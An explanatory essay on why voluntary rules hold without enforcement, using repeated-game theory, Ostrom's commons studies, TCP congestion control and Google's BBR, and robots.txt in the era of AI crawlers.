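# Voluntary safety commitments and the mutual dependence that sustains them: internet norms and AI labs

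## Why a promise can hold without an enforcer

A voluntary commitment is a rule that a party says it will follow even though no law requires it to. The internet has long relied on such rules. For example, website owners use a file named robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay off certain pages, and for years the large search engines mostly complied. Companies that build advanced AI systems have made similarly voluntary safety promises, and one of them, Anthropic, later rewrote its policy so that some of its duties depend on what its competitors do. Parties follow such rules for their own reasons, and a commitment lasts about as long as those reasons do.

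Economists call a rule self-enforcing when it has no outside enforcer but each party still gains by keeping it, given how the others would respond to a breach. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) argues that a party stops keeping an agreement when the gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. Telser (1987), in a chapter of the same title, adds that the wronged party's only recourse is to end the agreement, and that nobody rules on whether the other side broke it on purpose or by accident. The chapter opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith against his interest "when the reasons which made him bind himself no longer exist". The line is more useful as a forecast than as advice, because someone who knows why a party bound itself can watch for those reasons to disappear.

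### Four reasons for keeping a promise

One reason is reciprocity. Each party complies on condition that the others do, and withholds something from those who do not. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Axelrod describes an example from the western front of the First World War, where small units that faced each other for long periods often held their fire, against the orders of their high commands. Each side could easily have shelled the ration wagons that crowded the road behind the enemy's trenches, but the enemy would have done the same in return. The two sides did not have to like or trust each other, because each could cut off the other's food. Reciprocity therefore requires mutual dependence, meaning that each party needs something that the others can withhold.

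Coordination works without any threat. Drivers keep to the same side of the road as everyone else because switching sides would only cause a collision. Each wants the others to conform, but nobody has to withhold anything to keep them in line, and the rule holds even between strangers who will never meet again. Many technical standards work the same way. Such rules are easy to confuse with rules that depend on a threat, since people comply with both. But a rule that nobody gains by breaking is not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating always benefits the cheater in the short run. Ostrom (1990), a political scientist who studied how villages share pastures, forests and irrigation water, complained in *Governing the commons* that many analysts presume every problem of collective action to be such a dilemma.

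A party may also keep its promise because breaking it would help bring on a disaster that would hit that party along with everyone else. Ostrom cites McKean's study of Yamanaka, a Japanese village, during the depression of the 1930s. Almost all the villagers were breaking the rules of the common forest by sneaking in at night and cutting trees above the size limit. They stole out of desperation but tried to restrain themselves to preserve the commons, and inspectors who saw them kept quiet. Shared exposure to a disaster is enough to stop a party from breaching only if the party's expected loss from its own breach exceeds its gain. Suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 100 for the party, and breaching would gain it 2. If its breach raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the expected loss is 1, and the gain outweighs it. If the breach raises the chance by three points, the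 expected loss is 3, and the party keeps its promise whatever anyone else does. A party that doubts the danger, or thinks its own breach would add little to it, will expect the smaller loss and so has reason to breach. Retaliation adds little here, because a party that answers a breach with another breach raises the danger to itself.

Reputation with outsiders can also sustain a promise. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) studied how the market, rather than the courts, makes firms perform. A company that breaks a public pledge may lose customers, staff or a government's goodwill, so it may keep the pledge even after every competitor has dropped theirs. The pledge then depends on outsiders, who must notice a breach and care about it. Among the villagers Ostrom studied, a reputation for reliability in one kind of dealing was an asset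 in others. Even there, reputation and shared norms were not enough, and all of the long-lived systems also put effort into monitoring people and penalising those who broke the rules.

Reciprocity is the only one of the four reasons that requires the parties to the rule to be able to withhold something from one another. It is also the reason most at risk when they stop needing each other, and the only one for which the theory gives an exact condition.

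### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two scientists at the Rand Corporation devised the prisoner's dilemma around 1950. Two players each choose whether to comply with a shared rule or defect, which means breaking it for their own gain. In the version Axelrod uses, each player gets $3 (R) if both comply and $1 (P) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 (T) and the other gets nothing.

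If the game is played only once, defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a player who complies, and 1 instead of 0 against one who defects. So both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying.

Repetition can change this, depending on how much the future counts. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round of the relationship counts today, including the chance that there is one. Suppose that both players threaten permanent retaliation: each complies until the other defects, and from then on defects for good. A player who always complies can expect

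R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A player who defects now collects T once and P in every later round:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d).

Complying is at least as good when the upper sum is no smaller than the lower one. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and collecting the terms in d gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, Telser's comparison gives a threshold of 2/4, or 0.5, so players can sustain the rule if they value the next round at least half as much as this one. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) also treat the unwritten part of the bargain between a firm and an employee as an equilibrium of a repeated game.

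P deserves the most attention because it represents the outside option, what a party can get if the relationship ends. If the players come to need each other less, so that each gets 2.5 a round after a breakdown instead of 1, the threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8. At P = 3 the threshold reaches 1, and no discount factor below 1 can sustain compliance. The payoffs from defecting and from mutual compliance are the same as before, but the threat of ending the relationship no longer deters defection, because a defector ends up no worse off than under mutual compliance.

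The same condition can take a form that makes the dependence visible:

T − R ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × (R − P).

The left side is the gain from defecting today, and the right side is what the relationship adds in each later round, R − P, weighted by patience. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, had defined dependence by much the same two quantities without game theory. A party depends more on another the more it wants what the other provides, and less the more easily it can get it elsewhere.

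Everything so far assumes that the others notice a breach at once and respond in the next round. If it goes unnoticed for longer, so that the defector collects T for k rounds before anyone reacts, the comparison becomes R ≥ (1 − dᵏ)T + dᵏP, and the condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5 and R = 3, the lowest discount factor that sustains compliance is then as follows.

| Payoff after a breakdown (P) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 12 |
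|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 3 | none | none | none | none |

Slow detection of a breach can weaken a promise as much as a decline in the parties' need for each other. A pair with P = 1 that takes four rounds to notice a breach needs more patience to keep the promise than a pair with P = 2.5 that notices at once.

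### How a commitment stops binding

Much of the detailed work on this condition comes from the study of cartels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, examines when firms can hold prices above the competitive level without an enforceable agreement. Such collusion harms customers, but the firms face the same problem as any group trying to keep a rule that no court will uphold. In the report's basic case, two identical firms split a profit that either could take entirely for one round, and the threshold is again 0.5. The report then changes one feature of this case at a time.

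One party can gain a better outside option without quarrelling with the other. Emerson imagines two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates and take turns as equals. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and meets A but not B. A now depends less on B, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate. A's alternatives change before A's conduct does, so changes in alternatives are worth watching for.

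The example also shows that one-sided dependence can break a rule built on reciprocity, because each party has its own threshold and the rule holds only if all of them are met. If P is 3 for one party and 1 for the other, the rule will fail however patient the weaker party is. Instead of leaving at once, the stronger party may demand better terms, since in Emerson's account one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. In a group, he expected the least dependent member to break away first. If, as he assumed, the members a group values most are also welcome elsewhere, those are the members it loses.

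Groups can respond to members who depend on them less by giving those members more. Emerson had status in mind, and Ivaldi and colleagues analyze the commercial equivalent, market share. A firm with lower costs than its rival has less to fear from a price war. If the cost gap is a quarter of the efficient firm's margin at the collusive price, collusion with an equal split of the market requires a discount factor (the weight firms place on future profits) of at least 0.67. Giving the efficient firm a larger share lowers this to 0.57. It cannot go lower, because an even smaller share would tempt the other firm to cheat.

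Newcomers with no stake in the rule weaken it indirectly, by reducing what a defector stands to lose later while leaving the immediate gain from defecting unchanged. In the two-firm case, a 50% chance each round that an entrant will appear and wipe out that round's profit raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. Ostrom listed clear boundaries first among the features that long-lived commons share, for a related reason. If outsiders can take what the members have built up, restraint today may bring the members no benefit later, and each member does best to take what it can now.

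Axelrod's results favoured a quick response to defection, because a defector who goes unchallenged learns that defecting is worthwhile. This surprised him, since he had started out believing that one should be slow to anger. He concluded that an arms control agreement can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they pile up. Some rules make detection almost effortless. Under the irrigation rotations that Ostrom describes, the farmer whose turn comes next waits at the channel while the current user finishes, so neither can easily steal time from the other.

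A promise is harder to sustain when a breach looks like bad luck. Ivaldi and colleagues consider firms that see only their own sales, in a market where demand sometimes vanishes. A month without customers may mean that a rival has cut its price or that nobody was buying. To deter cheating, the firms have to fight a price war after every such month, even when no one cheated. If demand has a one-in-four chance of vanishing each month, the threshold is 0.67 even if the price war never ends, and if the chance is one in two, the scheme cannot work.

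The discount factor d itself falls when the game is likely to end sooner. A party that would give a certain next round a weight of 0.95, but sees only an even chance that it will happen, has a discount factor of 0.475, just short of what the basic game requires. Salmi (2024) adds that each player's risk of leaving counts. If each of two players stays from one round to the next with probability d, independently of the other, and neither knows when it will leave, the game behaves like an endless one with discount factor d². If each has a 70 per cent chance of staying, the discount factor is 0.49, which is too low, although 0.7 would be enough.

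Cooperation is harder to sustain when the final date is known than when it is uncertain. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a chain store that faces rivals in 20 towns, one after another. In the last town the store has no reason left to protect its reputation, so it accommodates the rival. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth town would not deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Technological change can also bring the end closer. If each round carries a one-in-five chance that one of two firms will make a discovery that drives the other out, Ivaldi and colleagues put the threshold for cooperation at 0.63. If the chance is one in two, cooperation becomes impossible.

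A larger prize for defecting raises T. Raising T from 5 to 11 in the basic game lifts the threshold to 0.8, the same as raising P to 2.5. Even a temporary increase can be enough to make defecting worthwhile. Colluding firms are most tempted to cheat when demand is high and about to fall, because they can gain a lot today and would lose little next year. Parties who expect such a moment can sometimes prepare for it. When a drought gave the farmers of Shiwa, another Japanese village in Ostrom's account, a strong motive to break the dikes for water, all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency was over.

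### Limits of the model

With more players, the temptation grows and each player's share of the benefit shrinks. For n identical firms, the threshold in Ivaldi and colleagues is 1 − 1/n, which gives 0.67 for three firms and 0.9 for ten. Actual cartels do not fit the model neatly. The economists Davies and Olczak report that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very unequal size. But they call the evidence indirect, and members of a prosecuted cartel may well have talked to one another, which the firms in the model do not do. Much also depends on whether the others can punish a defector without hurting those who complied, as they can by refusing to deal with the defector alone. They cannot if their only response is for everyone to abandon the rule.

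Even between two parties, punishment must hurt the defector enough to deter and still be worth carrying out after the breach. Permanent retaliation also hurts the side that imposes it, since both sides then receive P instead of R. Milder strategies exist, such as Tit for Tat, the program that won Axelrod's computer tournaments. It complies in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so a defector who returns to compliance is forgiven one round later. This makes defection easier to recover from, because a player can defect, accept one round of being exploited (a payoff of 0) and return to mutual compliance. In the basic game, d must be at least 2/3 to make this unprofitable, while permanent retaliation deters defection when d is at least 0.5.

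Ostrom's fieldwork is the strongest evidence that real communities do not answer a single infraction with permanent retaliation. Models in which one infraction sets off general defection, she wrote, "do not describe the behavior observed in our case studies". The villagers promised to follow the rules, except in dire emergencies, as long as most others did the same. A first offence usually brought a small penalty, and repeated offences brought larger ones, up to banishment. The rules often made enforcement take little effort or even rewarded it, although theorists had expected nobody to volunteer, since the enforcer bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Guards on the Spanish irrigation canals kept part of the fines, and anyone who kept watch learned whether the others were complying, which they needed to know to decide whether to keep complying themselves.

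In a federation of irrigation societies in the Philippines, members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid and sometimes dangerous labour a year, and turned up for roughly 94 per cent of it. Besides boundaries, monitoring and graduated penalties, Ostrom's eight design principles include rules that suit local conditions, a say for most users in changing them, cheap ways to settle disputes, a government that does not challenge the users' right to organise and, in larger systems, several layers of organisation. She called the list speculative, and she had picked these cases because they had endured. The cases were also favourable because populations were stable and families, who expected their grandchildren to farm the same plots, cared a great deal about the future.

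Finally, when d is above the threshold, lasting compliance is possible, but so is lasting defection, since a player who expects the other to defect does best to defect too. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers little help in predicting which will emerge. The condition is therefore more useful for identifying commitments that reciprocity cannot sustain than for predicting that the rest will last, and a commitment that fails the test may still survive through coordination, shared exposure or reputation. Axelrod partly explains how compliance can start among parties who expect the worst of each other. A lone cooperator among defectors does badly, but a small cluster can hold out if its members deal with one another often enough and treat those who reciprocate differently from those who do not.

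## TCP congestion control: slowing down on a shared network

Computers on the internet send data over links they share with strangers, and since 1988 most of them have slowed down when those links fill up. No law requires this. The rule is part of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which splits a file or web page into packets, sends them and resends any that do not arrive. A sender that ignores the rule can take capacity from those that follow it. Congestion control therefore resembles a huge repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that the players do not know who they are playing against and cannot retaliate, so something other than reciprocity kept the rule in force.

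### The collapse of 1986 and the remedy

Routers pass packets from one link to the next and keep a queue of packets waiting for a busy link. When the queue is full, they drop whatever arrives next. In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The internet then had about 10,000 users, according to *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history by ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network.

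*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the way programmers had implemented TCP. A sender waits for the receiver to acknowledge each packet and resends the packet if a timer runs out first. On a network at 75% load, the time for a packet to travel out and its acknowledgement to come back (the round-trip time) can vary by a factor of sixteen, but the timers in use could cope with loads of 30% at most. Above that level, senders resent packets that were merely late. The duplicates lengthened the queues, which delayed more packets and led to more duplicates. Engineers use the term congestion collapse for this state, in which extra traffic reduces the amount of useful work the network does.

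The remedy included a better timer, a more gradual way to start a connection and a rule for adjusting speed. Under the rule, each sender limits how many unacknowledged packets it has in transit. It raises this limit, called the congestion window, by one packet per round trip until a packet is lost, then halves it. The sender raises the limit gradually but cuts it sharply because a network becomes congested easily and recovers slowly. Packet loss was a convenient signal of congestion because packets were rarely damaged in transit and every existing router already dropped packets when overloaded.

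Jacobson and Karels tested the rule with four machines at the laboratory, each sending a megabyte to a partner at the university over one slow link. Without the rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions. Each pair should have received about 6 kilobytes per second, but one got 8, two got 5 and one got 0.5. Needless duplicates took up a quarter of the link's capacity. With the rule, the senders retransmitted only 89 of 8,281 packets and used the whole link, although two got nearly twice as much capacity as the other two.

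Some of the new software also benefited a sender that adopted it alone. In a test of a single connection, the gentle start raised the data rate from 7 to 16 kilobytes per second, out of a possible 20. A computer centre therefore had good reason to install the update whatever its neighbours did, and the update also included the halving rule.

### How fast a compliant sender can go

The rule implies a speed limit, which Mathis, Semke and colleagues, in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, derived from a simple picture. Suppose that the window climbs to W packets, a loss cuts it to W/2, and it climbs again. At one packet per round trip, the climb takes W/2 round trips. The window averages 3W/4 along the way, so the sender gets 3W²/8 packets out between losses. If the network loses a fraction p of all packets, there is one loss for every 1/p packets, so

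3W²/8 = 1/p, which gives W = √(8/(3p)).

The average window, 3W/4, is then √(1.5/p) packets. Dividing by the round-trip time gives the speed:

rate ≈ (packet size / round-trip time) × √(1.5/p).

With packets of 1,460 bytes (11,680 bits), a round trip of 100 milliseconds and a loss rate of 1%, the first factor is 116,800 bits per second and the second is √150, or about 12.2, so the sender gets about 1.4 Mbit/s. Many receivers acknowledge only every second packet, which slows the growth of the sending rate and lowers the result to about 1.0 Mbit/s.

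Mathis and colleagues found that the formula fits long transfers with light to moderate packet loss. It does not fit short transfers, which end before the window settles into a regular cycle, or connections that lose so many packets at once that they must stop and wait for a timer.

Even when all senders comply fully, they do not get equal shares of bandwidth. Speed is inversely proportional to round-trip time, so a server 10 milliseconds away gets ten times the speed of one 100 milliseconds away at the same loss rate.

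### What a cheat gains

A sender can cheat by backing off less. If it cuts its window by an eighth after each loss instead of by half, the same calculation gives √(7.5/p) instead of √(1.5/p). Its speed rises by a factor of √5, so the sender in the example would get 3.2 Mbit/s instead of 1.4.

An easier way is to open several connections, each of which follows the rule. The spread of download accelerators such as FlashGet prompted Zhang, Towsley and Gong (2005) to study this practice in *TCP Connection Game*. If users with equal round-trip times share one bottleneck, the link that limits everyone's speed, each user's share of its capacity equals their share of the open connections. Among ten users with one connection each, everyone gets 10%. If one of them opens four instead, that user gets 4/13, or 31%.

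Another connection always brings a larger share, so every user in this game opens as many as possible. If all ten users open four connections each, every user's share returns to 10%, but the loss rate is higher. A user who cares only about speed gains by cheating and loses little when everyone cheats, so the threat of a breakdown deters almost nobody, as in the repeated game.

As users open more connections, the loss rate approaches 100% and the effort spent on each delivered packet grows without limit. But Zhang and colleagues show that the inefficiency stays bounded if users also take into account the effort of sending packets that never arrive. They suggest that this partly explains why the habit of opening several connections did not bring the network down.

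Ignoring losses is much more harmful. Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated three TCP senders sharing a 1.5 Mbit/s link with a fourth sender that transmitted at a constant rate regardless of losses. The higher that rate was set, the more the TCP senders backed off, until the fourth sender had nearly the whole link.

In a second simulation, the constant-rate traffic had to cross a link of only 128 kbit/s after the shared link. Most of its packets crossed the shared link and were then dropped at the next router, so sending faster delivered no more data and only took capacity from the other senders. When three of the four senders behaved this way, useful traffic on the shared link fell to 10% of normal. Floyd and Fall thought the largest unresolved congestion danger of the time was this kind of collapse, in which links are busy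 with packets that will never arrive.

### Why so few senders cheated

Floyd and Fall found no concrete incentive for an individual user to comply with congestion control, and in some cases they found a reward for not complying. Fear of another collapse is a poor explanation for why users comply, because one user among thousands or millions barely changes the chance of a collapse. Reciprocity is also a poor explanation because, as Floyd and Fall point out, users have no information about the people they are competing with, so any penalty has to come from the network itself.

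Most users never chose a congestion control algorithm and ran whatever came with their computer, so the makers of operating systems effectively made the choice. A maker whose software runs on many machines has less incentive to cheat, because those machines compete with one another for capacity. Suppose a maker changes its software so that each machine behaves like two ordinary connections. If it supplies 1% of the senders on a link, its customers nearly double their speed. If it supplies half, they gain 33%, and if it supplies 90%, they gain only 5%, because each customer takes nearly all of its extra capacity from the firm's other customers. A large maker would also bear much of the blame for any collapse that followed. Floyd and Fall described social pressure on designers and vendors not to release software without congestion control, but doubted that it would be enough on its own.

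Compliance was nearly universal in the part of the system that operating-system makers controlled. According to Floyd and Fall, all TCP software that conformed to the standard had followed the limits on raising and cutting the window since 1988. Application programmers showed less restraint where they had a choice. A download accelerator can open extra connections without changing the operating system, and by the late 1990s some companies were shipping audio and video software that performed better because it did not slow down as TCP does.

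Most people had never heard of a congestion window, and that probably protected the rule for a while. But once accelerators like FlashGet packaged the gain as a product, users took it without needing to understand TCP.

Part of the remaining restraint is explained by how little most users could gain from sending aggressively. In 1999 most people still connected at 56 kbit/s or less. When a user's own modem is the bottleneck, an aggressive sender mostly takes capacity from that user's other downloads. Web pages were also often too short for the rule to matter much. But this does not explain the restraint of universities and companies with fast connections, whose long transfers did compete with other people's.

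Greed could also backfire, depending on the version of TCP. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues analyzed a game in which every sender tunes its own congestion control for maximum speed. They looked for Nash equilibria, outcomes where no sender can do better by changing only its own settings, and examined how efficiently the network would run in them.

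| TCP version | Router's method of dropping packets | Result when all senders are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Reno | Drop-tail: drops new arrivals when the queue is full | Reasonably efficient |
| SACK | Drop-tail | Very inefficient |
| SACK | RED: drops some packets at random before the queue is full | Very inefficient |

Reno, the older version, handles several losses in quick succession badly and often has to stop until a timer runs out. A sender that transmits too aggressively causes itself such losses, so it has a selfish reason to hold back. With SACK (selective acknowledgement), the receiver lists exactly which packets have arrived, and the sender can repair many losses without stopping. This helped honest senders, but it also removed the penalty for sending too aggressively. Akella and colleagues concluded that the earlier internet could have survived selfish users, but that the internet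 of their own day was vulnerable to them.

The internet did not slide into the bad equilibrium as SACK spread, although it should have if self-interest had been the main restraint on senders. Defaults fit the evidence best, since they explain both why compliance outlasted the private reasons for it and why cheating appeared first in applications. This explanation also implies that the rule depended on a few engineers who cared about the network as a whole, and on few other people having a convenient way to change those engineers' choices.

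### Penalties from the routers

Jacobson and Karels had already written that software at the endpoints could prevent overload but could not ensure fair shares, because only the routers handle all the traffic on a link. They expected future routers to protect themselves by dropping most of the packets from a misbehaving machine. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* gave this idea a theoretical basis by showing that the outcome for selfish users depends crucially on how network switches schedule their traffic.

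By 1999 Floyd and Fall thought that the internet could no longer rely on goodwill because it had stopped being a small, close-knit community. They cited Axelrod's work on cooperation and argued that TCP's cooperative sharing would stay stable only if users had no long-term incentive to break it. They proposed that routers look for heavy senders during congestion and restrict those that failed one of three tests.

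One test uses the speed formula to calculate the most that a compliant connection could send. The router can measure the loss rate on its own link and estimate the largest packet size and the shortest plausible round-trip time. A second test checks whether a sender slows down when losses rise. If the loss rate rises fourfold, a compliant sender should halve its speed, so the router might flag one that is still sending at more than 90% of its earlier rate. The last test flags any connection, whether or not it is compliant, whose share of the traffic exceeds ln(3n)/n, where n is the number of connections losing packets. With ten such connections, the limit is 34%.

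A router would lift the penalty once congestion ended or the sender slowed down properly. Floyd and Fall hesitated over how harsh the penalty should be. If the router only limited a cheating sender to the speed of a compliant one, the sender would lose nothing by cheating. A lower limit would deter cheating, but it would also hurt honest senders whom the router had misjudged. Such mistakes were likely, because a router cannot see a connection's true round-trip time and encryption can hide which packets belong together.

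The tests also assumed that cheats were rare. Floyd and Fall designed them to pick out a few offenders among many compliant senders and said they would not work as a substitute for compliance. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000), a statement of best practice for the internet's standards body, also called for more work on routers that can deal with unresponsive traffic. Akella and colleagues, however, found that a very simple mechanism could restore efficiency even among selfish SACK senders, without requiring the router to keep a record of every connection.

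### Google's BBR

In 2016 Google published BBR, a congestion control algorithm that estimates how fast the path can deliver data and how long an uncongested round trip takes, then sends at the estimated speed instead of treating packet loss as a signal to slow down. Google made it the default for its own services, including YouTube, which accounted for about 11% of US internet traffic. A company that sends an enormous amount of data was thus choosing the algorithm, a choice previously made mostly by makers of general-purpose operating systems.

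*Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) explained why one BBR connection could take much more than an equal share of a link. On a 10 Mbit/s test link with a long queue, a single BBR connection took about 40% of the capacity while competing with 16 connections that used Cubic, an older algorithm that slows down on loss. The Cubic connections shared the rest, which left each with less than 4%. An equal division would have given every connection about 6%.

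The cause is how BBR tests for spare capacity. In one of every eight round trips, it sends 25% faster than its estimated speed. If the link is already full, the extra packets cause losses for everyone. Connections using older algorithms back off but BBR does not, so its next estimate is higher. It would eventually take the entire link if its packets in transit weren't capped at twice its estimated speed times its estimated round-trip time.

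A short calculation shows where the cap stops it. Let p be the older connections' share of the link, c the link's speed and q the number of packets that fit in the queue. If the queue is full and very long, nearly all packets in transit are in it, and BBR has (1 − p)q of them. Its estimate of its own speed is (1 − p)c. Every ten seconds it almost stops sending in order to measure the round-trip time without its own packets in the way, but the older connections' packets are still in the queue, so it measures pq/c. The cap is therefore

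2 × (1 − p)c × pq/c = 2p(1 − p)q.

BBR stops growing when its (1 − p)q packets reach this cap, which happens at p = 1/2. This result doesn't depend on the number of older connections, so one BBR connection takes half the link whether it competes with one of them or sixteen. Pausing for measurement lowers its average share to about 40%. When Ware and colleagues doubled the cap in their test software, BBR's share while sending rose to about 75%, as the model predicts. Their full model predicted BBR's speed when competing with Cubic with a median error of 5%.

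Google's early tests looked reassuring because they set one BBR connection against one Cubic connection. Slides by Ware and colleagues show BBR getting 40% of the capacity in that matchup and Cubic getting 60%, which makes BBR appear generous. Google's engineers also presented the cap as only a safety mechanism, so the outcome against many competing connections looks more like an oversight than a deliberate attempt to take capacity.

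Whatever the motive, the people who lost capacity could not respond, because they had no way of knowing that a stranger's video had slowed their downloads. Academic researchers found the problem by testing Google's published algorithm with laboratory equipment. Google also had less reason for restraint than a company whose software runs on nearly every machine. In the earlier example, a firm with 11% of the senders would raise its customers' speed by about 80% if each of its connections behaved like two.

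The 40% figure applies to the first version of BBR on an emulated home connection. Google has since revised the algorithm, partly because of another problem, in which BBR's bursts nearly starved older connections on links with short queues. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far the existing models apply as the protocol evolves, so the old figure is not a reliable guide to how much capacity BBR takes from other traffic today.

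### When the bottleneck is no longer shared

BBR matters less if its traffic rarely competes with other traffic for a full link. McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren observed in *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers* that network operators have increasingly installed equipment that enforces fair shares. A common method is fair queuing, in which the router keeps a separate queue for each connection or customer and serves the queues in turn. Floyd and Fall also simulated a version of fair queuing, and the constant-rate sender that had crowded out three TCP senders now got only about a quarter of the link.

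If a network operator gives each connection its own queue, a user can still gain by opening more connections. Giving each customer a single queue prevents this, because extra connections only divide that customer's own share, and an aggressive video stream can't slow down anyone outside the household.

Content networks have also reduced competition between different users' traffic by storing popular videos and files on servers close to the people who request them. The traffic crosses fewer shared long-distance links, and the customer's own line is more often the slowest part of the path. Many applications also need less than that line can carry, such as a video that plays at 5 Mbit/s on a 100 Mbit/s line.

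In 2023 some networking researchers proposed that queuing methods, capacity planning and the limits of applications now determine how much capacity most connections get, rather than competition between congestion control algorithms. They called this a hypothesis and said it needed more measurements to confirm. If they are right, users stopped depending on one another's restraint before anyone exploited that dependence on a large scale, and the unfairness BBR shows in the laboratory does little harm outside it.

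That is probably the best explanation of why no crisis followed, but the resource is still shared, because neighbours' traffic travels over common links. Operators now divide the capacity, so each user depends on the operator's equipment for protection that once came from other people's software. If the operator hasn't installed that equipment and the link is full, a compliant sender is as exposed as before.

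Separate queues also do less to prevent collapse than to prevent unfairness. When Floyd and Fall gave each connection an equal turn in the simulation with three constant-rate senders, useful traffic still fell to 35% of normal, because the router used those senders' turns to transmit packets that the next router would drop. Only the senders could avoid that waste, by slowing down when their packets didn't arrive. Most senders still do this, and even BBR adjusts its speed to what the path delivers, so the internet has never had to rely on routers alone.

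## Web crawlers and robots.txt: access in exchange for visitors

A website can identify who is taking its pages far more easily than a TCP sender can identify who is crowding a shared link. Crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, usually give a name with every request, and a site can refuse to serve any of them. For most of the web's history, search engines ran the most important crawlers, and search engines and sites needed each other about equally. The robots.txt file, which lists the pages a site wants crawlers to skip, therefore rested on mutual dependence in a way congestion control never did. AI companies want the same pages but send sites far fewer visitors than search engines do.

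### The file and the standard

Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site. Search engines and other crawler operators adopted it, and it served as an informal standard for more than 20 years, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) workshop. The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a formal version, RFC 9309, in September 2022. Koster wrote it with three Google employees.

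A short file might read:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

In the first group, the site owner asks crawlers in general to skip one folder. In the second, the owner asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to skip the whole site. A crawler follows the group that names it, or the group with the asterisk if none does.

*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, also specifies what crawlers should do when a site's robots.txt file is missing or unavailable. If the file doesn't exist, a crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server fails when the crawler requests the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. Crawlers should not rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so compliant crawlers should pick up rule changes within about a day.

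None of this gives a site control over access. The standard describes rules "that crawlers are requested to honor" and states that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." The IETF's June 2022 draft had "expected to obey" instead of "requested to honor". The standard uses the word MUST for much of what crawlers do, but in IETF documents that word marks what a program has to do to conform, and conforming is optional. Koster and colleagues advise owners who want real control to use a security measure such as a login. They also warn that listing a folder in robots.txt reveals its location to everyone.

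### What sites and search engines exchanged

For 30 years most sites let search engines in for free, and search engines credited the sites by linking to them, as McKay and Spina (2026) recall in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*. The links brought readers, who brought advertising revenue and sales. Search engines needed pages to search, so each side could withhold something the other depended on.

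The dependence was uneven, however. In October 2026 Google supplied 91% of the referrals counted by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, according to SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026). A site that blocked Google would lose most of those visitors, while Google would lose one site among millions. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* notes that publishers are much less likely to block Google's crawler, Googlebot, than other crawlers, probably for this reason.

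Google followed the file anyway, most likely because it had little to gain from ignoring it. A site that wants visitors tends to block only pages such as shopping carts and internal search results, which are of little use to a search engine. In terms of the repeated game, the gain from defecting (T − R) was small, so even a weak threat could deter Google. Breaches were also easy to detect, because a site's server can log every request. Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt?* attributes Google's and Bing's compliance to reputation, since their business depends on trust.

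### Training, search and fetching pages for a user

AI companies visit websites for several purposes, and the larger companies use a separately named bot for each. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) distinguishes bots that collect training data, bots that feed AI search engines, and bots that open a page to answer one user's question.

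| Purpose | OpenAI's bot | Anthropic's bot | What the site gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | No visitors |
| Indexing pages for AI search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | Links next to answers |
| Opening a page for a user | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perhaps a link, though the user may already have the answer |

Crawling for training data differs most from the old exchange. The AI company keeps a copy of each page and can go on using it after the site blocks its crawler, and it can often find similar text elsewhere. Its payoff after a breakdown (P) is therefore close to its payoff from complying, so a threat to end the relationship has little effect. The company also gains more from defecting than a search engine did, because the pages it wants are the ones the site most wants to protect.

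AI search creates a more lasting need for sites, since answering questions about current news requires current pages. But it sends them fewer readers than a list of links does. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor to robots.txt, cites Pew's finding that users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. When a summary appeared, they clicked a source cited in it in only 1% of visits. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show them more often for questions people can answer without clicking.

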